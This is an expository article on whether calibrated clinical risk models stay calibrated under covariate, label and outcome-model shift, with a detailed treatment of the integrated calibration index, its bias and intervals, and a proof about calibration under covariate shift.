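# Whether a calibrated risk model stays calibrated under dataset shift, and how the integrated calibration index is used to check it

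## Risk models, calibration and the ways a population can change

A risk model takes facts about a person, called covariates, and returns the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Doctors use risk models to judge whether a patient has a disease now (diagnosis) or will have some event later (prognosis). We write x for the covariates, f(x) for the predicted risk, and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if it occurs and Y = 0 if it doesn't. A good f(x) should come close to the true risk, p(x) = P(Y=1 | X=x), which is the share of people with covariates x who have the outcome. We can't observe p(x) directly, because each patient either has the outcome or doesn't. To check a predicted risk of 20%, we have to gather many patients with that prediction and count how many have the outcome.

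ADNEX is a typical case. It estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumor is malignant. Surgeons can use this estimate to choose between an advanced and a conservative operation, and a common recommendation is to choose the advanced one when the predicted risk is at least 10%. The developers built ADNEX on data from 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, then used it as a worked example on 894 later patients, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor.

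### Ranking people and getting the probabilities right

Discrimination is how well a model ranks people by risk. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, also called the c-statistic), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in the 894 women, which is very good.

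ADNEX did worse on calibration, which is whether the predicted probabilities match what happens. The average predicted risk was about 40%, but 49% of the women had cancer, so there were 23% more cancers than predicted. The model ranked the women in nearly the right order of risk but gave most of them a probability that was too low.

The AUC can't detect this because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery.

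*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a less artificial example. A validation study in 2 million patients in the United Kingdom compared two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham. The AUC was 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Someone who chose by AUC alone would pick NICE Framingham and treat almost twice as many men.

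### Four levels of calibration

"The probabilities are right" can mean several things. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, sorted the meanings into four levels, each stricter than the one before it:

1. Mean calibration: the average predicted risk equals the overall outcome rate, E[f(X)] = P(Y=1).
2. Weak calibration: the predictions also have the right spread. To check, one fits the regression logit P(Y=1) = a + b · logit f(x), where logit is the logarithm of the odds. The intercept a should be 0 and the slope b should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.
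3. Moderate calibration, or calibration at each predicted risk: among people with a predicted risk of s, a share s has the outcome. In symbols, P(Y=1 | f(X)=s) = s for every value s that occurs.
4. Strong calibration, or calibration at each covariate value: f(x) = p(x) for every x that occurs.

Mean calibration is easy to achieve, since a model that gives everybody the overall outcome rate has it. The standard way of fitting a logistic regression also guarantees weak calibration on the data used to fit the model. In one simulation in the 2016 paper, the outcome depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, and the fitted model used the raw value. On the 10,000 simulated patients used to fit it, the intercept and slope were perfect, but the model was still wrong over parts of its range.

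The error was visible in the calibration curve, which plots the observed outcome rate as a smooth function of the predicted risk. For a model with moderate calibration, the curve is the diagonal line. The integrated calibration index (ICI) summarizes the curve as one number, the average distance between the predicted risk and the curve. In the ADNEX example, the calibration slope was 0.93, close to the ideal of 1, so the spread of the predicted risks was about right. However, the curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal, which means the predicted risks were too low nearly everywhere.

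A patient would want strong calibration because it makes the predicted risk correct for people with exactly her covariates, but it is close to impossible to verify. Van Calster and colleagues simulated four predictors with three possible values each, which makes 81 kinds of patient. With 100 patients in the validation data, many kinds had a single member, and the observed rate for a single patient can only be 0 or 1. With 10,000 patients to build the model and another 10,000 to check it, the 81 points still didn't lie on the diagonal of the calibration plot. They did so only with 10 million of each, even though the conditions were favorable because the fitted model had exactly the right form. To be strongly calibrated, a real model would need the right form, the right coefficients, every nonlinear effect and interaction, and predictors free of measurement error. A single continuous predictor,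 such as age in days, can produce as many kinds of patient as there are patients.

The researchers call strong calibration utopian and advise developers to aim for moderate calibration. They have good reason to think that is useful enough, because they proved that a moderately calibrated model never leads to decisions worse, on average, than treating everyone or treating no one. They compared decisions by net benefit, which is the number of people rightly treated minus the number needlessly treated, with the second number weighted according to the treatment threshold. However, the averages in the proof are taken only over the population in which the model is calibrated.

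### Right for every prediction, wrong for every person

Suppose half the people in a population belong to a group with a true risk of 0.1, the other half belong to a group with a true risk of 0.3, and group membership is a known covariate. A model that predicts 0.2 for everybody is moderately calibrated, because the average risk is 0.2, but it is not strongly calibrated, because its prediction is off by 0.1 in each group.

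Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.2 for each of 1,000 people. In the low-risk group, 50 of 500 people have the outcome, and in the high-risk group, 150 of 500 do. Overall, 20% have the outcome, so the model has perfect moderate calibration, and its calibration curve is a single point on the diagonal. But the prediction is off by 0.1 for every person, because the risk is 0.1 in one group and 0.3 in the other. If a drug is worth giving above a risk of 25%, everyone in the high-risk group should get it, but with this model nobody does. The guarantee about net benefit still holds, because using the model is equivalent to treating no one and therefore no worse.

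The general rule behind the arithmetic is

P(Y=1 | f(X)=s) = E[ p(X) | f(X)=s ].

The outcome rate among people with a predicted risk of s is the average of their true risks. Moderate calibration requires only that this average equal s. In the example, the average equals s because the two groups are the same size, and it would not if their sizes differed.

The same cancellation also happens in models that rank people better than chance. In another simulation, Van Calster and colleagues took a model with four predictors and made two of the coefficients too large and two too small. The calibration curve lay exactly on the diagonal, although the 81 kinds of patient were scattered around it.

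Strong calibration is relative to the covariates in the model. If nobody had recorded which group people belong to, 0.2 would be the true risk given the recorded data, and the constant model would be strongly calibrated.

### Source, target and three kinds of shift

The source population is the one on which developers trained a model and found it calibrated. The target population is the one in which someone wants to use it, such as another hospital, another country, or the same hospital ten years later. Dataset shift is any difference between the two.

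For a risk model, a population is a joint distribution of covariates and outcome, P(X,Y), which records how common each combination is. There are two ways to split it into factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y).

The first split separates who is in the population, P(X), from the risk for each kind of person, P(Y|X), which for a yes-or-no outcome is the true risk p(x). The second separates how common the outcome is, P(Y), from the characteristics of people with and without it, P(X|Y). The main kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same. The subscripts S and T below stand for source and target.

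Covariate shift means that the distribution of predictors differs between the source population S and the target population T, so P_S(X) ≠ P_T(X), while the risk given those predictors stays the same, so P_S(Y|X) = P_T(Y|X). *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts ten-year risk of cardiovascular events from age and diabetes, and that is trained in general practice and then used in a diabetes clinic. A minority of patients in general practice have diabetes, but the clinic's patients all do. This is covariate shift if patients of the same age and diabetes status, such as 60-year-olds with diabetes, have the same risk in both places.

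Label shift means that P_S(Y) ≠ P_T(Y) while P_S(X|Y) = P_T(X|Y). Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, gives the example of a model that reads lung X-rays when a pandemic makes a viral pneumonia far more common. Infected lungs look the same on the scan as before, but more patients have them. By Bayes' rule, a given ambiguous scan is now more likely to come from an infected patient, so the true risk p(x) has risen. Covariate shift also changes the mix of scans, but it leaves p(x) unchanged. Specialists do confuse the two. The developers of Head2Tails, a recalibration method for data in which some classes are rare, described their setting as covariate shift, but Moreo thinks label shift fits it better because only the class proportions change.

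Outcome-model change, which machine-learning papers often call concept shift, means that P_S(Y|X) ≠ P_T(Y|X): people with the same covariates have different risks in the two populations. A likely example is EuroSCORE, a model for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports its performance over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, as patients became older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, while observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Covariate shift alone could in principle have widened this gap, if the patients who became more common were those whose risk EuroSCORE had overstated all along, but better anesthesia, surgery and aftercare are a much more plausible explanation. The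 c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so a hospital that monitored only discrimination would not have noticed that calibration was getting worse.

Common causes of outcome-model change, according to *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), are differences in the standard of care and in prognostic factors missing from the data, such as genetic alterations in a tumor. Because of the second cause, whether a shift is an outcome-model change or a covariate shift can depend on which covariates the model includes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model of death from COVID-19 built on patients from before vaccination. Such a model would badly overestimate risk after the vaccine was introduced. If the covariates x don't include vaccination status, this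 is an outcome-model change, since patients with the same x now have a lower risk. If x does include it, the change may be a covariate shift, but toward vaccinated people, who were absent from the source population.

### What medical writers mean by case-mix

Medical papers more often use the term case-mix, with varying meanings. In hospital statistics it is the mix of cases that a hospital treats. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, use it broadly, for the distribution of the predictors, other relevant characteristics such as treatment, and how common the outcome is. Van Amsterdam proposes a narrower, causal definition, in which a shift in case-mix is a change in the distribution of whichever is the cause, the covariates or the outcome. In prognosis the covariates usually help to cause the outcome,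 so a shift in case-mix is a covariate shift. In diagnosis the disease causes the symptoms, so it is a label shift. Van Amsterdam acknowledges that real models often combine both causal directions. For example, a diagnostic model may include age, which no disease causes.

Differences in case-mix are normal. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a study of ovarian tumors at 17 centers in seven countries. The mean age of patients at the nine largest centers ranged from 43 to 56, and 26% of patients at specialized oncology centers had a malignant tumor, compared with 10% elsewhere.

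A change described as "case-mix" can have more than one cause, however. The Wells score for deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in a deep vein) was developed in hospital outpatient clinics, where 3% of the patients it classed as low-risk had a clot. In primary care, the figure was 12%, according to Riley and colleagues. They attribute the difference to a different selection of patients with suspected thrombosis, which may well be right, but two mechanisms would fit that explanation. The low-risk group contains many kinds of patient, so its rate can be higher in primary care because the riskier kinds are more common there, even if the risk of each kind is unchanged. Or patients with identical covariates may have a higher risk in primary care because the doctors there select patients on something the score leaves out.

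The outcome rate among people with a predicted risk of s is the average of their true risks, so it can change because the true risks change or because the mix of people with that prediction changes. The rule for the constant model covers both possibilities. If a model is calibrated in the source population, what must the source and target have in common, and how strict must the calibration in the source have been, for the model to be calibrated in the target as well?

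## The integrated calibration index: definition, calculation and precision

To check whether a model is still calibrated in a target population, a researcher draws the calibration curve there and judges how far it lies from the diagonal. This is hard to do by eye, so Austin and Steyerberg (2019) proposed the ICI in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics*. A plot covers the whole range of predicted risks, but most patients usually fall in a small part of it, so the part of the curve farthest from the diagonal may apply to very few of them. Two curves that cross are hard to rank, especially if they come from separate papers. The calibration intercept and slope are easier to compare, but they can miss a bend in the curve.

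### Definition and relatives

Let c(s) be the height of the calibration curve at a predicted risk of s, and let φ(s) be the density of predicted risks in the population under evaluation. Then

ICI = ∫₀¹ |s − c(s)| φ(s) ds.

The density gives more weight to more common predicted risks. An ICI of 0.02 means that patients' predicted risks differ by an average of two percentage points from the outcome rate among patients with the same prediction.

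The ICI averages the absolute values of the gaps, so an overestimate for low-risk patients can't cancel an underestimate for high-risk patients. Errors among people who share a predicted risk can still cancel, so the ICI measures moderate calibration, not strong calibration. The constant model that predicted 0.2 for everybody has an ICI of 0, although its mean pointwise error, the average of |f(x) − p(x)|, is 0.1.

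A useful lower bound follows from the definition. The average of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the average, so

ICI ≥ |P(Y=1) − E[f(X)]|,

and the two sides are equal when the curve stays on one side of the diagonal. The curve for ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model, lay almost entirely above the diagonal, so its ICI must have been close to 0.09, the difference between the cancer rate and the average predicted risk.

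Austin and Steyerberg also summarize the same gaps with E50, the median gap, E90, the gap that 90% of patients don't exceed, and Emax, the largest gap anywhere on the curve. Emax is the oldest of these and comes from the biostatistician Frank Harrell, who also suggested the average gap in one sentence of a textbook. That average is the ICI, and his software computes it under the name Eavg.

Researchers in machine learning more often use the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort people into bins by predicted risk, take the absolute gap between the average prediction and the outcome rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. Van Calster and colleagues call the ICI a smoothed version of the ECE. A bin can include people with quite different predictions, whose errors may cancel, and the ECE depends on where the analyst puts the bin edges. The ICI doesn't use bins, but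 it depends on the smoothing method. The estimated calibration index (ECI) averages squared gaps instead of absolute ones, so a few large gaps affect it more.

### Calculation

A validation study observes outcomes of 0 and 1 for a limited number of patients, so it can only estimate c(s). The calculation has five steps:

1. Compute each validation patient's predicted risk, using the model with its original coefficients.
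2. Fit a smooth curve of the outcomes, coded as 0 and 1, against the predicted risks.
3. For each patient, take the absolute difference between the predicted risk and the height of the curve at that risk.
4. Average the differences over all patients. This takes care of φ(s), because common predicted risks contribute more patients to the average.
5. For a 95% interval, draw a new sample of the same size from the patients with replacement, repeat steps 2 to 4 on it, and do this a couple of thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of the interval. Statisticians call this a bootstrap.

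Steps 2 to 4 take three lines of code in the statistical language R. The usual smoother is loess, a form of local regression. To find the height of the curve at 0.20, loess fits a parabola to the outcomes of the patients whose predicted risks are nearest to 0.20, giving the closest patients the most weight, and uses the parabola's value at 0.20. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists the settings that Austin and Steyerberg used, in which 75% of all patients contribute to every point. This wide window makes the curve smooth, but each part of the curve then depends on patients with rather different risks. The main alternative is a restricted cubic spline, which joins cubic pieces into one curve that is straight at both ends.

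### Four models of death after a heart attack

Austin and Steyerberg applied the index to models that predict death within 30 days of admission for a heart attack. They trained the models on 9,298 patients from April 1999 to March 2001 and tested them on 6,932 patients from April 2004 to March 2005, using 33 covariates such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. Two of the models were logistic regressions, one with linear effects and one with splines for the continuous covariates. The others were a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and boosted regression trees, which add up many small trees fitted one after another. An earlier comparison of these methods had found that the spline regression had the best discrimination and overall accuracy, but the calibration curves did not make clear which model was best calibrated.

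| Model | ICI | E50 | E90 | Emax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, straight-line effects | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.238 |
| Logistic regression, splines | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.227 |
| Random forest | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| Boosted regression trees | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.182 |

The logistic regressions have the lowest ICI, and the random forest has the highest, with twice their average gap, but the random forest has by far the lowest Emax of the four models. Both rankings accurately describe the same curves. The straight-line regression was off by at most 0.023 for 90% of patients, but its gap reached 0.238 somewhere among the patients with the highest predicted risks. The random forest's gap never exceeded 0.066, but it was almost that large for many patients.

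Among patients with a predicted risk of 5% or less, the forest was as well calibrated as the logistic regressions, with an ICI of 0.006, but it was worse at higher predicted risks. Its ICI was 0.025 between 5% and 10%, against 0.009 and 0.003 for the regressions, and 0.052 above 10%, against 0.026 and 0.028.

The data support the ICI ranking better than the Emax ranking. The difference in ICI between the spline regression and the random forest was 0.014 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.020). The difference between the spline regression and the boosted trees was 0.008 (95% interval 0 to 0.015), so that comparison is closer than the paper's claim of superior calibration suggests. For Emax, every interval for a difference between two models included zero. Emax is the largest gap between predicted and observed risk, which usually occurs where there are few patients, and a few deaths can change it substantially.

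The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, an older check that compares observed and expected outcomes in groups, rejected all four models, with p-values of 0.0043 or less. It rejected both a model with an ICI of 0.013 and one with an ICI of 0.027, so a measure of the size of miscalibration is more useful here than a test.

The test patients came to hospital at least three years after the training patients, so the study is a mild case of dataset shift. But it doesn't show how much calibration the models lost, because Austin and Steyerberg report no ICI for the earlier period.

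### Simulations and the choice of smoother

Austin and Steyerberg ran two sets of simulations. The log-odds of the outcome were x + a₂x² in one, where x is a normally distributed covariate, and x₁ + x₂ + a₃x₁x₂ in the other. They varied a₂ and a₃ from 0.1 to 1, drew training and validation samples of 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 people each, and repeated every setting 1,000 times. Each time they fitted a correct model and a misspecified model that left out the squared term or the product term.

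For the misspecified models, the ICI, E50, E90 and Emax all rose as the omitted term grew, as measures of miscalibration should. For the correct models, all four fell toward zero as the samples grew, and Emax fell the most. The design can't separate the two causes of this fall, because the training and validation samples grew together. A larger training sample makes the coefficients more accurate, which lowers the true ICI, and a larger validation sample makes the estimate of the ICI less noisy.

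The choice of smoother had a modest effect. With the correct models, splines gave the highest values and lowess, an older R version of local regression, gave the lowest. In the heart-attack data, changing the smoother moved the ICI of any model by at most 0.003, but this reversed the order of the two logistic regressions. It also moved the Emax of the straight-line regression from 0.238 to 0.158. Comparisons of the ICI between a source and a target population should use the same smoother and settings in both.

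### When the ICI moves and the curve doesn't

The ICI depends on the calibration curve and on how many people have each predicted risk. Suppose a model overstates risk a little at the low end and a lot at the high end, and its calibration curve is identical in general practice and in a referral hospital. The ICI will be larger in the hospital if patients there tend to have higher predicted risks.

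| Predicted risk | Observed rate | Gap | Share in general practice | Share in referral hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 70% | 20% |
| 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 5% | 40% |

In general practice the ICI is 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0195. In the referral hospital it is 0.20 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.03 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.054, almost three times as high, although a predicted risk of 0.20 is wrong by the same amount in both settings. E50 rises from 0.01 in general practice to 0.03 in the hospital, and E90 rises from 0.03 to 0.10, while Emax is 0.10 in both.

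The ICI can also fall when calibration gets worse, which is easier to miss. Suppose the model moves from the hospital to general practice and the gap between predicted and observed risk doubles at every level of predicted risk. The ICI falls from 0.054 to 0.039, so a monitoring report that listed only the ICI would wrongly show an improvement.

Austin and Steyerberg saw that different distributions of predicted risk would complicate comparisons between studies, and they suggest a remedy, though they don't try it out. With individual patient data, an analyst can standardize the index to one reference distribution:

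standardized ICI = ∫₀¹ |s − c_T(s)| φ_ref(s) ds,

where c_T is the calibration curve in the target and φ_ref is the density of predicted risks in the reference population, for instance the source. In practice this means fitting the curve on the target patients, reading off the gap at each source patient's predicted risk, and averaging over the source patients. In the example, the standardized ICI of the referral hospital is 0.0195, the same as in general practice, so the whole of the difference came from the spread of predicted risks.

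A hospital deciding whether to use the model needs the ordinary ICI in the target, which measures how far off the predictions are, on average, for the patients who will receive them. To find out whether the calibration curve has changed, a researcher needs the standardized ICI instead.

Standardizing also has limits. If the source has many patients with a predicted risk of 0.02 and the target has none, any value the smoother produces for the curve there is a guess. The standardized index also holds fixed only how many people have each predicted risk, so a change in the kinds of people at a given risk can still change c_T.

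Van Calster and colleagues go further and advise against directly comparing models using results from datasets that reflect different populations. Austin and Steyerberg, however, list being able to compare calibration across studies as one advantage of a single number. For the raw ICI, the example above favors Van Calster and colleagues' advice.

### Noise pushes the index up

The CalibrationCurves package on CRAN, the public archive of R software, comes with a tutorial that trains a logistic regression on 1,000 simulated people and tests it on 500 others from the same simulation. The average gap is 0.047 even though the population hasn't changed. Some of this gap is real miscalibration, since 1,000 people don't determine the coefficients exactly, and some is an artifact of taking absolute values.

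Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) explain this upward bias in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*. At any predicted risk, the estimated curve may be slightly too high or too low by chance. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the estimated gap may be +0.01 in one study and −0.01 in the next, and the average over many studies is zero. But the ICI uses absolute values, so both studies contribute 0.01. Sadatsafavi and colleagues call this folding, because taking the absolute value folds the negative half of the distribution onto the positive half.

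If the true gap at some point is e and the estimated gap has a normal distribution around e with standard error σ, the expected absolute gap is

σ√(2/π) · exp(−e²/2σ²) + e · [2Φ(e/σ) − 1],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a true gap of zero this equals about 0.80σ. For a true gap of one standard error the overstatement shrinks to about 0.17σ, and for two standard errors it nearly vanishes. So folding inflates the ICI most when the model is good and the sample is small.

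Sadatsafavi and colleagues measured the effect in the GUSTO-I trial, which had 40,830 heart-attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They set aside 32,000 patients for validation and fitted a logistic regression with seven covariates to the other 8,830. They fitted the same regression to only 500 of those 8,830, to get a model that really was badly calibrated. Then they estimated the ICI of both models in validation samples of different sizes, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. The averages were:

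| Validation patients | Good model, raw ICI | Good model, corrected | Poor model, raw ICI | Poor model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0130 | 0.0067 | 0.0194 | 0.0144 |
| 2,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0041 | 0.0170 | 0.0155 |
| 8,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0033 | 0.0164 | 0.0160 |
| 32,000 | 0.0044 | 0.0039 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |

The models are the same in every row, so any trend in the raw ICI down the column is bias. The good model's raw ICI was three times as high with 500 validation patients as with 32,000, and even a perfectly calibrated model would have scored 0.0120 in a sample of 500. The poor model's true ICI is nearly four times the good model's, but in samples of 500 its raw ICI was only one and a half times as high.

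This matters for dataset shift because source samples are often large and target samples small. Suppose a developer reports an ICI of 0.005 from 20,000 source patients and a small hospital finds 0.013 among 500 of its own. The hospital may conclude that calibration has worsened even if only the sample size differs. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that this also affects fairness comparisons, because the smaller of two ethnic groups will tend to have the higher ICI even if the model is equally well calibrated in both.

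The corrected columns come from a method that the researchers call global inversion. It assumes that each true gap is k times the estimated one, with k between 0 and 1, and finds the k for which the formula above would produce, on average, the raw ICI that the analyst observed. The corrected ICI is k times the raw one. In one of their examples, with 248 people, the raw ICI was 0.055 and a perfect model would have scored 0.043. The method gave k = 0.68 and a corrected ICI of 0.038.

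The correction reduces bias, but estimates from small samples remain imprecise. In simulations with a perfectly calibrated model, whose true ICI is zero, it lowered the average loess estimate from 0.0245 to 0.0083. Across 30 settings with miscalibrated models, it cut the average bias from 0.0087 to 0.0024. But the typical distance between a single estimate and the true ICI fell only from 0.0127 to 0.0124, and with one of the other smoothers it grew by 10%. A hospital with only one study therefore gets an estimate about as uncertain as before.

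Smoothing itself adds a small error. In a simulation in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026), a model that predicted the exact true risk had an ICI between 0.0008 and 0.0041, even though the curve was fitted to the true risks, which have no outcome noise.

### What the interval covers

Folding also distorts the usual bootstrap interval. Each resample yields a positive ICI, so the interval never includes zero, even for a perfect model, and the whole interval is too high. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest applying the correction inside every resample. Global inversion can return exactly zero, and if it does so in at least 2.5% of resamples, the 95% interval reaches zero and the data are compatible with moderate calibration. Nobody has yet established how often such intervals contain the true value.

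The bootstrap in steps 1 to 5 treats the model as fixed, so its interval reflects only the uncertainty from the validation patients. In the heart-attack study, Austin and Steyerberg also resampled the training patients and refitted the model in each of 2,000 rounds. Their interval for the straight-line regression, 0.008 to 0.024 around an estimate of 0.014, therefore also includes the uncertainty from fitting the model to a sample of training patients.

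Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, show how much the ICI's 95% interval can depend on whether the model is treated as fixed. They developed a model on 1,231 patients from one region of GUSTO-I, 99 of whom died, and validated it on 1,717 patients from a region in the United States, 95 of whom died. The ICI was 0.0178. With the model held fixed, the interval ran from 0.0090 to 0.0266. When they also allowed for uncertainty in the model, it ran from 0.0015 to 0.0340, and 68% of the variance came from the development data. For the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, only 12% of the variance came from the development data.

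A hospital about to install a model with fixed coefficients wants the narrower interval, because it will use only that model. The wider interval suits a researcher asking whether models developed in the same way, on the same number of patients, tend to be calibrated in such a population. If a paper reports an ICI with an unlabeled interval, the reader has to guess which kind of interval it is.

Van Calster and colleagues repeat the early advice that a validation study should have at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller outcome group. They add that more specific calculations now exist, and that comparing the calibration of models often takes more data. The GUSTO-I results suggest that the early advice is too lenient for the raw ICI of a good model. At a death rate of 7%, a sample of 2,000 has about 140 deaths, which meets the minimum, but the average raw ICI in such samples was 0.0071, about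 60% above the figure for 32,000 patients. For the poor model, 2,000 patients were nearly enough. A sample large enough to detect serious miscalibration can still be too small to confirm that a model has kept a very low ICI.

### Direction, thresholds and current guidance

An ICI of 0.02 can come from a model that overestimates every risk by two percentage points or from one that underestimates every risk by two points, and the two would lead to opposite mistakes in treatment. The easiest remedy is to report the average observed risk minus the average predicted risk alongside the ICI. In the American validation region that difference was −0.0174 and the ICI was 0.0178. The ICI was barely above the lower bound given earlier, so the model must have overestimated risk along nearly the whole curve. It predicted about 125 deaths and there were 95. If the difference had been close to zero with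 the same ICI, the model would have overestimated risk for some patients and underestimated it for others, and only the plot could have shown which.

Two models with the same ICI may also be miscalibrated at different levels of predicted risk. Austin and Steyerberg suggest computing the index within a range of predicted risk, as they did for low-, medium- and high-risk patients. For a treatment decision, the natural choice is the range around the treatment threshold. Austin and Steyerberg recommend the full range for most purposes, though, and both they and Van Calster and colleagues prefer net benefit for judging whether a model helps with decisions.

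Austin and Steyerberg also write that no universal threshold exists for an acceptable ICI, that the acceptable value depends on the clinical setting and the consequences of wrong predictions, and that the index is most useful for comparing models. Published studies support this. In the heart-attack study, a random forest with an ICI of 0.027 was the worst of four models. Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a Glioma Transcriptomic Signature Against a Clinical Reference Model*, tested a gene-based model of death from brain tumors on 664 patients from another study. They found a higher ICI, 0.045 at 36 months, and describe the model as well calibrated. They don't explain why that value is acceptable, but their description may be reasonable, since 247 of those patients died and an error of four or five points matters less against a risk of 40% than against a risk of 5%.

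A model that gives everybody the overall outcome rate has an ICI of zero, so ranking models by ICI alone would put it above ADNEX. The ICI is therefore informative only alongside a measure of discrimination.

Van Calster and colleagues leave the ICI out of the core set of measures and plots they recommend for every validation study. The set consists of the AUC, a smoothed calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks in people with and without the outcome. They argue that a model can overestimate risk in one range and underestimate it in another, which is obvious from a plot but not from a summary number. The version published in December 2025, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, keeps the same set. Steyerberg, who helped to introduce the ICI, is a co-author of this guidance.

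Sadatsafavi and colleagues take a more favorable view of summary numbers, which they consider legitimate for comparing models, samples and subgroups. They recommend correcting the bias of any such number published with a calibration curve, preferably by global inversion. The two positions are easy to reconcile for a single validation study, because the plot contains all the information in the ICI and more. They differ when a health system wants to follow one model across 50 hospitals or 40 quarters, because nobody can rank that many curves by eye. A standardized, bias-corrected ICI, reported with the signed difference, is then a sensible screening tool for finding the hospitals whose plots need a closer look.

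## Why a model that is right at every covariate value stays calibrated

Suppose a model predicts the true risk for every kind of patient in the source population, so that f(x) = p(x). Someone then uses it in a target population with a different mix of patients, where each kind of patient still has the same risk. The model's predictions are still correct there. For example, if 60-year-olds with diabetes have a ten-year risk of 0.2 in general practice and the model predicts 0.2 for them, both their risk and the prediction are still 0.2 in a diabetes clinic, even though the clinic sees many more of these patients.

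*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) notes in one line that a classifier that is right at every covariate value stays calibrated when the covariates shift. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (2023) makes a similar point for continuous outcomes, that a model that is right for each individual keeps its quality under such a shift, while one that is right only on average may not. Van Amsterdam stated the result for risk models as a theorem and proved it.

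### The theorem and its proof

Let e(x) = |f(x) − p(x)| be the model's error for people with covariates x. The average of e(x) over a population is the mean pointwise error, which we write as E_S[e(X)] in the source and E_T[e(X)] in the target. The theorem has three conditions:

- The model is right in the source: f(x) = p(x) wherever the source has people, so E_S[e(X)] = 0.
- The true risk p(x) is the same function in both populations, so the shift is a covariate shift.
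- The target is absolutely continuous with respect to the source. This means that any set of covariate values with probability zero in the source also has probability zero in the target.

Under these conditions, E_T[e(X)] = 0 as well.

To prove this, let B be the set of covariate values where f(x) and p(x) differ. The error is positive on B and zero elsewhere, so its average over the source can be zero only if B has probability zero in the source. By absolute continuity, B then has probability zero in the target too. Because p(x) is also the true risk in the target, e(x) is the model's error for target patients, and no error in a probability can exceed 1. So

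E_T[e(X)] ≤ 1 · P_T(X in B) + 0 · P_T(X not in B) = 0.

Van Amsterdam's printed proof has one implication backwards. It relies on the target having people wherever the source does, but it needs the source to have people wherever the target does. Suppose the source covers ages 40 to 70 and the target covers ages 40 to 90. The printed implication holds because every age in the source also occurs in the target, but the model can still be wrong about everyone over 70. The theorem itself has the condition the right way round, so the mistake is only in the proof.

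The theorem guarantees only calibration. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, simulated a continuous outcome that varied more among people with a high covariate value, who were more common in the target. A regression of exactly the right form had a mean squared error of 22.5 in the source and 45.8 in the target. It predicted the average outcome at each covariate value about as well as before, but the target had more people whose outcomes are hard to predict. The same can happen with a yes-or-no outcome. If everyone in the source has a risk of 0.05 and everyone in the target has a risk of 0.5, a perfect model's Brier score goes from 0.0475 to 0.25. So a worse Brier score in a new hospital is not evidence that the model has lost its calibration.

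### The ICI is never larger than the mean pointwise error

Van Amsterdam calls the mean pointwise error the integrated calibration index, but it is not the index that Austin and Steyerberg defined. The two are related by a short inequality. The calibration curve has the height c(s) = E[p(X) | f(X)=s], so

|s − c(s)| = |E[ f(X) − p(X) | f(X)=s ]| ≤ E[ |f(X) − p(X)| | f(X)=s ],

because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. Averaging both sides over the predicted risks in the population gives

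ICI ≤ mean pointwise error.

So if the mean pointwise error in the target is zero, the ICI there is also zero, and the theorem covers both. The two quantities are equal when all the errors among people with the same predicted risk have the same sign. Otherwise the ICI is smaller, as it was for the constant model that predicted 0.2 for everybody.

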